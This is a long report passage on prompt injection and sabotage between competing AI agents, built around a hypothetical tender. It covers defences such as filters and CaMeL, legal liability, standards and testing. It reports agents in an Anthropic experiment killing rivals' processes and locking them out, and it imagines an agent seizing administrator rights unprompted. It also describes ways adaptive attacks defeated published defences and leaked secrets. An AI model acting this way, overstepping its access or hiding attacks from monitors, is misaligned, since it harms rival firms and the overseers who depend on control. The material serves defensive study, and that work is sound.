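The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that sabotage is rarely recorded even among people, and that almost all field studies of it come from sport, where referees record fouls. An agent's owner may see only a lost sale or a large bill. The agent's final answer may show no sign of an attack, as happened thousands of times in the competition on planted instructions. A company that discovered an attack might prefer not to tell its customers that a competitor had fooled its agent.

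## Limiting what a hostile agent can achieve

Birch may never notice an attack on its agent, let alone prove who was behind it, so it needs defences that work even if it can do neither. Filters depend on a program recognising an attack before the agent acts on it. Training and careful instructions depend on the model resisting an attack it has read. Containment is designed for the attacks that succeed, and limits what the agent can do afterwards.

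### Filters

A filter is usually a small language model that labels incoming text as safe or unsafe. Its developers train it on ordinary requests and known attacks. A firm can add a filter without changing its agent, and the filter will stop many careless attacks.

Attacks are hard to filter out when they resemble the agent's normal work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past a filter with what looked like a routine note about a new company policy. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block genuine ones. On the tender board, Alder could post a "reminder" that bids must include a breakdown of costs, which a hospital group might also write.

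*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested defences against injections disguised in this way. Across three families of models, rewording outside text before the agent read it worked better than a filter built on Llama Guard 4. But the benefit of each defence varied a lot between models, and no defence tested removed the risk in finance. The filter was tested in only 45 trials per condition.

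### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give its principal's instructions priority over outside text, which *CARI* (2026) calls instruction-hierarchy training. Birch's order to keep its lowest price secret would then outrank any request on the tender board.

The model learns this ranking from examples and still has to work out from the text who is speaking, so an attacker can pose as a higher authority. The ranking helps only when instructions conflict, so it doesn't protect against a false energy price. Training a model to resist hostile agents may also have side effects, as the vending machine contests suggested.

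Some simpler defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the principal's request after the outside text. The paragraph about provenance in Security Arena was also a prompt-based defence.

### Attackers that adapt

Nasr and colleagues, mentioned earlier, retested twelve published defences. Their attackers repeatedly tried a text, scored the result and revised it. Some were programs that searched for better wording, and others were language models trained to attack. More than 500 people also took part in a competition. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

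| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
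| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Most had originally reported rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a common test of agents with tools.

The rates aren't comparable with each other, because the researchers mostly reused each defence's own test. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort defeating it would take. The programs that attacked filters could see the filter's confidence score, which Alder's agent would rarely see. But people with limited information also found ways past every defence the researchers gave them. In one subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

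Several later papers accept the criticism. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training method, claims protection only against fixed attacks. The paper also tests an adaptive attacker, but in most set-ups the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count that failure as evidence of robustness.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a much cheaper adaptive attack. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on agents running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some defences still protected agents, especially those that restrict the system around the model. The agent swarms that Kurakin and colleagues built in 2026 also show that training alone has not solved the problem.

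### Reading a rival's offer and paying

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to keep an agent safe even when a prompt injection manipulates a model. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text.

Suppose some of Birch's machines break down after the tender. Birch asks its agent to buy a week's washing from Alder if the price is no more than $2,000. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

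1. A planning model sees Birch's request but not Alder's offer. It writes a short program that fetches the offer, finds the price, pays Alder if the price is within the limit, and otherwise reports back to Birch.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the offer and returns the price, say $1,800.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
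4. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code checks the details and their tags, then allows or refuses it.

Suppose Alder's offer contains a hidden instruction to pay $20,000 into a different account. The planning model never sees the instruction. The reading model might obey it, but can't pay anyone. If the reading model returns $20,000 as the price, the program reports back to Birch. The account number comes from Birch's own list of suppliers, so the offer can't change it. If the planning model had mistakenly taken the account number from the offer, a policy could refuse the payment because of the number's tag.

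Tags can also protect secrets. If only Birch may read the file with its lowest price, the interpreter can refuse to send Alder anything calculated from that file.

Birch would need to choose its policies carefully. The $1,800 comes from Alder's offer, so a rule that no outside value may affect a payment would block the purchase. The bid also depends on Birch's costs, so Birch would have to make an exception to disclose the bid.

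### Security and completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran each of 16 tasks three times without an attack, then repeated the tasks with nine different injections. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary runs completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
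| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

Separating the models provided most of the protection. Even without policy checks, only five of 622 attacks succeeded. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan would never include. The checks stopped the remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. These completion rates are uncertain because they come from only 16 tasks, but another team found a similar rate when CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 office messaging tasks.

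These attacks were all fixed in advance, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker that adapts. Such an attacker would still have to find a way to influence the plan, and better wording alone may not be enough.

Planning in advance also reduces the number of tasks agents complete, even without any policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents on 112 industrial tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. Negotiation would probably be difficult for the same reason, since a useful reply depends on the other side's last message.

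CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. If everything Birch's agent did used 2.8 times as many tokens, the bid would take 840,000 and each of Alder's questions 28,000. Alder's 42nd question, rather than its 171st, would then leave too few tokens for the bid. A defence against injection can therefore make resource denial easier, unless Birch gives the bid its own budget.

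### What Alder could still do

CaMeL can't detect a dishonest offer. Alder could quote $1,800 for washing that it has no staff to do. The price would be within Birch's limit, every tag would be correct, and Birch's agent would pay. Birch could require a second quotation or pay only after delivery, but someone has to think of these business precautions when making the request.

Garby and colleagues describe a similar case from the banking tasks. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay whatever bill it contains, but the attacker has replaced the bill, so the attack looks exactly like the task. Garby and colleagues report that four separate systems have trouble with such cases or exclude them from the attacks they are designed to prevent.

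Their own agent, Randori, rehearses its program with simulated tools, and the planning model can approve certain uses of outside data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with its checks on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both involving the replaced bill. When the planning model could not approve uses of outside data, Randori blocked that attack too, but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

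Alder could also influence which part of a plan runs. If it guessed Birch's limit, it could quote just over it, at $2,001, and leave Birch without clean sheets while Birch's agent waited for an answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The planning model has already approved both outcomes, so the agent is working as designed.

Open-ended requests are riskier. When a user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that would carry out whatever action the file named. When CaMeL's policies were turned off, this let an attacker choose the action. An agent that Birch tells to "do whatever the tender documents require" could have the same problem.

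CaMeL's tracking of secrets also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a public note to "below $90,000" and changes it only if Birch's lowest price is higher. If the price is lower, the note keeps its public tag even though it now reveals something about the secret price. CaMeL also doesn't track its retries of failed programs, so each refusal could reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Seventeen answers would identify any whole-dollar price below $131,072. But Alder would first need some influence over the program, and the planning model isn't supposed to read Alder's text.

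### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' records and told another to send a summary to a colleague. The records contained a planted instruction for the agents to email the data to an outsider.

The coordinator treated the records as untrusted, but it copied the summary into its message to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

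To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and never with split messages. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test showed no security benefit for that model.

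Birch could use split messages among its own agents, but using them with its haulier's agent would be harder because the two firms would have to agree on a format and trust each other's tags. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only groups in which each agent takes orders from a single superior. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on risks between interacting agents as still largely exploratory.

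### Accounts, signatures and isolation

One form of containment, much older than language models, is to give each agent on a shared machine its own account with access only to the files and programs it needs. Birch could go further and use a separate agent to answer questions, one that has never seen Birch's lowest price. No jailbreak could make that agent reveal the figure, though clever questions might still help Alder estimate it.

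Progent applies similar limits to an agent's tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack did no better, but only one was tested, and it was written by hand. The limits also reduced the completion rate on office tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%, and the agents needed about 15 times as many model calls.

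Authentication lets an agent check who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with another key. If the hospital group signed its messages, Alder's agent could no longer pose as an official. If each bidder had one registered key, Alder couldn't spread its questions over 171 accounts. A display name offers no such protection. In *Agents of Chaos*, an attacker could copy a name and open a new private channel, where the agent no longer had its earlier reasons for distrust.

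A signature doesn't make a message true. Alder could sign its false offer, and an agent under an attacker's control could sign whatever the attacker wanted.

When a firm suspects that someone has taken over its agent, it can disconnect the agent, cancel its keys and passwords, and restart it from a clean copy. The firm also has to clean the agent's memory files, or a prompt injection stored there may take effect again. When many agents are connected, isolating infected ones quickly raises the recovery rate and can end an outbreak. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model can fail together.

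Isolating an agent can also help the attacker, since a disconnected agent can't submit a bid. Birch would need a clean replacement or a person ready to bid instead.

### The Claude server runs again

Anthropic tested none of these defences in its experiment with three incompatible migrations, so their effects on those runs can only be inferred. Filters and instruction ranking would probably have changed little, because no outsider had planted instructions and each agent was doing what its own user had asked. CaMeL has the same limitation, because it protects a plan from outside text but does not stop the planning model from sabotaging a rival. It might also have made the migrations harder to finish, since programmers constantly revise their plans after seeing an error.

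Accounts without administrator rights would have helped most, since the kill scripts and lockouts both depended on those rights. But all three agents still needed to replace the same backend, and if each was able to, they could have kept overwriting each other's work. To prevent that, the server's owner would have to let each agent build and test its own version, and have a person or a separate program make the final switch to a new backend.

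These limits work only if the agents can't get around them. In another part of the study, 45 agents on Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and found 266. They had been told to look, but an agent with that skill might find a way to regain administrator rights if it pursued its task hard enough.

Signatures would have exposed some of the disguises. The Rust backend that was going to identify itself as the TypeScript version could not have produced the TypeScript agent's signature if that agent had kept its key on its own machine. Signed changes might also have shown the agents early that they were dealing with authorised colleagues. But a rival with administrator rights could have switched off the program that checked the signatures.

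A monitor could have noticed the kill scripts and suspended the agents responsible. But suspending only one agent would have helped the other two, and an agent might have framed a rival by writing code that looked like the rival's. Suspending all three and asking their users which language they wanted would have been safer. The agents that locked out their rivals were also isolating a suspected attacker, but they stood to gain from it, so someone outside the contest should decide when to isolate an agent.

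## Law, standards and testing for attacks between agents

Suppose the hospital group runs its tender on a shared server where each supplier's agent has an account. Alder tells its agent to win the contract and doesn't mention competitors. The agent finds a flaw that gives it administrator rights, locks Birch's agent out until the deadline has passed, and wins. Nobody at Alder ordered the lockout or knew about it. Birch wants compensation, and the hospital group wants to know whether anyone has committed a crime.

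The agent can't be the defendant, because AI agents are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). That leaves Alder, the employee who gave the agent its task, and perhaps the companies that built the model and the harness.

### Computer-misuse law

If an Alder employee had locked Birch out by hand, it would have been a fairly clear computer offence. This case is harder because such offences depend on what a person knew or intended.

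In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of data or a system, so the lockout probably qualifies. Lesser offences cover damage caused recklessly or without fault, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Alder's employee started an agent that had a legitimate account, and it would be hard to show that the employee intended the break-in that followed.

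The Act also lets victims sue, but in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. It does not allow claims for negligent software design, so it would be of little use against the model's developer.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Under the Act, causing an act counts as doing it, which makes the offence easier to apply to agents. Recklessness is also easier to prove than intent. The first time the agent locks out a competitor, nobody at Alder knows about any unauthorised act. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the employee had seen the agent do this last month and had run it again with the same access.

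In the European Union, Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with information systems. A company can also be liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed someone under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. This is close to what happened at Alder, but the rule requires a person to have committed the offence. National laws put the directive into effect, and some may go further.

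Resource denial raises another problem, because Birch's agent invites questions from anyone. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer millions of emails, and the English High Court held that a company's consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a US appeals court let a builder pursue its claim that a union had deliberately flooded its phones and inboxes. It rejected a separate claim of unauthorised access because anyone could call or write. Alder therefore couldn't defend 171 useless questions by saying the board was open, although both cases involved people accused of planning the disruption.

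### Negligence, contract and unfair competition

Negligence doesn't require intent, so Birch could argue that a careful firm would have supervised the agent, or at least told it to leave other bidders alone. The main obstacle is that Birch has lost only money. Courts in England and much of the United States are reluctant to make a defendant pay for a stranger's purely financial loss, partly because one careless act can cost many people money.

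Birch would also have to show what the lockout cost it. It might have lost the tender anyway. English courts can sometimes award part of the value of a lost chance, so if the contract would have earned Birch $300,000 and it had a one-in-three chance of winning, it might claim $100,000.

Contract law may be more useful, even though Alder and Birch never signed anything with each other. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), one yacht had sunk another before a race, and the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other because both had entered under the same club rules. Those rules made an owner who broke them liable for all the damage, so the sunken yacht's owner could recover more than the usual legal limit. The hospital group could similarly make every bidder accept responsibility for whatever its agent does to another bidder's agent, even if nobody intended it, so that a claim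 would not depend on Alder's state of mind.

Claims under unfair-competition law mostly depend on intent. In England, a claim for causing loss by unlawful means requires an intention to harm the claimant, and Germany's unfair-competition act forbids deliberate obstruction of competitors. But a competitor suing for false advertising under the US Lanham Act generally doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. A restaurant might therefore have a claim against a rival whose agent invented awards, though a court would first have to decide whether text that only buyers' agents read counts as advertising.

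The table gives a rough guide to how much depends on whether someone planned the attack.

| What Alder's agent did | If someone at Alder planned it | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Locked Birch's agent out of the server | Probably a crime in the US, the UK and the EU | Probably no crime, but perhaps a breach of the tender's rules |
| Sent 171 useless questions | Possibly a crime, if the aim was to disrupt | A breach only if the rules limit questions |
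| Posed as an official to get Birch's lowest price | Probably fraud or misuse of a trade secret | Alder may still not use the price once it knows how the agent got it |
| Posted false energy prices | Possibly fraud or unfair competition | Probably no claim |

### Whether existing law is enough

One argument that existing law suffices is that an agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for it. Some courts have already taken this approach. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the airline owed the passenger a duty of care as a customer, and a company may not owe the same duty to a competitor.

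Treating the agent as a tool doesn't establish intent either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody wrote the lockout into Alder's agent, so a court applying it would find no guilty knowledge on a programmer's part.

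The gap is therefore fairly narrow, covering an agent's first unprompted attack where the victim loses only money and no contract allocates the risk. It should shrink as evidence accumulates. Anthropic's account of agents that sabotaged each other after receiving incompatible tasks has been public since August 2026. A firm that now gives an agent broad access alongside a competitor's agent will find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

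New legislation has done little for firms in Birch's position. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it, and they can't claim for lost profits. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The provision on orders in the EU's market-abuse rules doesn't mention intent, which shows that legislators can write a rule that would cover an unprompted attack, but those rules apply only to financial markets.

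In practice, Birch's biggest problem may be evidence. All these claims assume that it can find out that Alder's agent caused the lockout.

### Linking an agent to someone who can answer for it

Chan and colleagues propose "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with each other and with everyone else. One part is *identity binding*, which verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate. The name needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it for a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

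An *agent ID* identifies one instance, a running copy of an agent with its own history, tools and memory. If Alder's agent created 171 sub-agents to ask one question each, their IDs could link them back to it. The tender board could then block the whole group without blocking every agent that runs on the same model.

An ID could also carry certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval and how it handles confidential information. The hospital group might admit only agents with certain certificates. But certificates are reliable only if the issuer checks the claims properly. Chan and colleagues cite the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the others, presumably because dubious sites had more to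 gain from a seal of approval. Chan and colleagues also warn that nobody may be able to verify promises about an agent's general behavior, which would include a promise never to sabotage a competitor.

Incident reports would help with attacks that the attacking agent's developer can't see. The company behind Alder's model might see its agent send a message, but not what the message did to Birch's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could file reports themselves, which would be especially useful when the attacker runs on private hardware that no provider monitors. They also expect floods of false reports, perhaps sent to distract regulators from real incidents. Competitors would also have a motive to file them, because a convincing false report could get a healthy rival suspended.

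Finally, *rollbacks* would void or undo an agent's actions. For example, two firms could agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other. Similarly, the hospital group could reopen its tender after a lockout. A rollback can't make Birch's lowest price secret again, and sellers may resist a system that leaves every sale uncertain. Rollbacks also create a risk of moral hazard, since developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes they can easily reverse. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for rollbacks through insurance, with premiums and deductibles.

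### Privacy, and agents that will not register

Identity systems have to collect personal information, which someone may steal or misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. It seems suitable for a public tender, where bidders have to identify themselves anyway, but not for an agent that helps someone look up a medical condition.

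IDs could also help attackers. If records of an agent's activity leak, an attacker can see which sites the agent often visits and plant instructions there. A system of IDs that lets Birch trace an attack to Alder's agent might therefore also help Alder's agent find the energy-price pages that Birch's agent reads.

An attacker that expects to benefit from anonymity won't register, and no scheme can force it to if it runs an open model on its own machine. But a scheme can let others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The tender board could refuse them from the first day. This would be much harder on the open internet, because an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a firm that turned away unregistered agents early on would lose most of its business. Chan and colleagues expect large online platforms to be important in getting identity binding adopted, since these platforms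 already verify drivers and sellers.

Some attacks avoid the ID check. Alder can mislead Birch's agent by publishing a false price bulletin on a web page, which the agent reads without asking for anyone's ID. IDs can also be stolen. Even a reliable ID shows only who ran the agent and doesn't establish whether they wanted the attack, so Birch would benefit most from tender rules that already made each bidder responsible for its agent.

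### What official bodies have covered

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked mainly on agents as victims of attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the centre helped design the analysis for the public competition on planted instructions discussed earlier. CAISI will receive data from the competition to improve its own tests. The post's examples are of harm to the agent's user, such as leaked data. The attacker could be a business rival, but CAISI doesn't treat rivals separately, and the competition didn't test whether agents attack each other.

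In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, including research on agent security and identity. Common identity standards would help a firm trace an attack by another firm's agent, but they wouldn't define what one agent may do to another.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This voluntary guidance advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and access, keep named people accountable, test and monitor the agents, and help users use them responsibly. If Alder had followed it, the lockout would have been less likely. But it mostly covers an organisation's own agents and the people who use them, and it gives a competitor no remedy.

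The EU's AI Act has set legal duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer has to document its models. Developers of the most capable ones must also test them against attacks, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A systemic risk has to affect the EU market significantly through a model's wide reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Sabotage that lost one firm a single contract wouldn't qualify, but a model that sabotaged competitors wherever firms used it might. The Act's list of serious incidents covers harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, but not lost business. The voluntary code of practice for these developers addresses attacks between agents more directly, by listing conflict with other AI systems among the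 model tendencies they should consider.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct treatment of the subject. Written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, it covers failures that arise when agents from different organisations interact, and distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent, as on Anthropic's contested server. In *federated* governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as in the laundry tender. In an open environment such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents.

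The distinction matters because a firm has less control at each step. If two of Birch's own agents fight, Birch can stop both. In the tender, Birch depends on the hospital group, and on the open internet it depends on public systems that may not exist yet. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who can act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can. Their analysis contains no binding rules or policy recommendations. They also leave out cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, which excludes a deliberate attack by Alder but not the unprompted lockout.

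### Testing agents against rivals

This guidance would not be very effective without a way to find out, before release, whether an agent attacks its competitors. Anderson pointed out that Vending-Bench Arena is almost the only test in developers' system cards of how agents behave together.

Anderson thinks testing agents one at a time is inadequate because a group may lack the safety properties of its members. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group, and a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also says Makins and colleagues showed that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

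A useful test would measure how much rivalry changes an agent's behaviour. The developer could give an agent the same task in three settings: alone on a server, beside an agent with an unrelated task, and beside an agent with a conflicting task, so that only one of them can succeed. If the agent ends other programs only in the third setting, rivalry is the likely cause. If it does so in all three, the agent is probably just careless. The developer could then vary what Anthropic's experiment kept fixed, such as administrator rights, a warning that colleagues might be present, and the models behind the other agents.

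The test should count harmful acts and the resulting losses, not only how each run ends. Anthropic, for example, counts some runs with lockouts as truces. The same runs could also show how well an agent withstands an attack if the developer reported how much of its work the agent completes against a rival that adapts, and how often it wrongly treats an honest competitor as hostile. The second measure is needed because an agent that ignored everyone would score well on resistance but be useless in a tender.

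Detecting rare attacks takes many test runs. If an agent attacks in none of 120 runs, the number Anthropic used for each model, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that entered the agent in 1,000 tenders might see about 25 attacks. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without an attack.

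Developers would also have to be careful about using the test results in training, because an agent could learn only to pass the test. Anderson warns that if attacks bring high rewards during training, adding another model to watch for them won't solve the problem, because the agents will be under pressure to attack more subtly or hide their attacks from the monitor.

### How experts rank the risk

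Developers have limited time for testing, so it matters how serious experts think these risks are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

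The five risks ranked highest for severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor were they in the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. The experts' average estimate for each of the 24 risks was still at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario. Multi-agent risks were not one of the five, so their estimate was between 5% and 10%.

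These estimates are probably somewhat too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

The ranking also provides little information about attacks on competitors. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, so commercial sabotage would have to become extremely widespread for its total cost to qualify. The category that included conflict between agents also covered collusion, chain reactions and security flaws. One expert described multi-agent systems as more a "catalyst" of other risks than a risk of their own, and experts who shared this view might have counted a large attack by agents under cyberattacks. The survey also came before Anthropic's server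 experiment and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, either of which might have changed some answers.

The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible. One argued that infrastructure providers carry much of the responsibility for multi-agent risks, because agents' requests pass through their networks and the providers could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues give this question as an example of a dispute that more data won't settle, since it depends on how much blame belongs to those only indirectly involved.

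By contrast, work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly in an earlier survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about priorities for research on AI reliability and security. The two results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. The earlier one multiplied a topic's importance by its tractability, meaning how much progress researchers could expect to make, for a maximum score of 25. A topic rated 3 for importance and 4 for tractability scores 12, so it ranks above one rated 5 and 2, which scores 10. Experts can therefore consider multi-agent interactions a good subject for research without thinking that they are among the gravest dangers.
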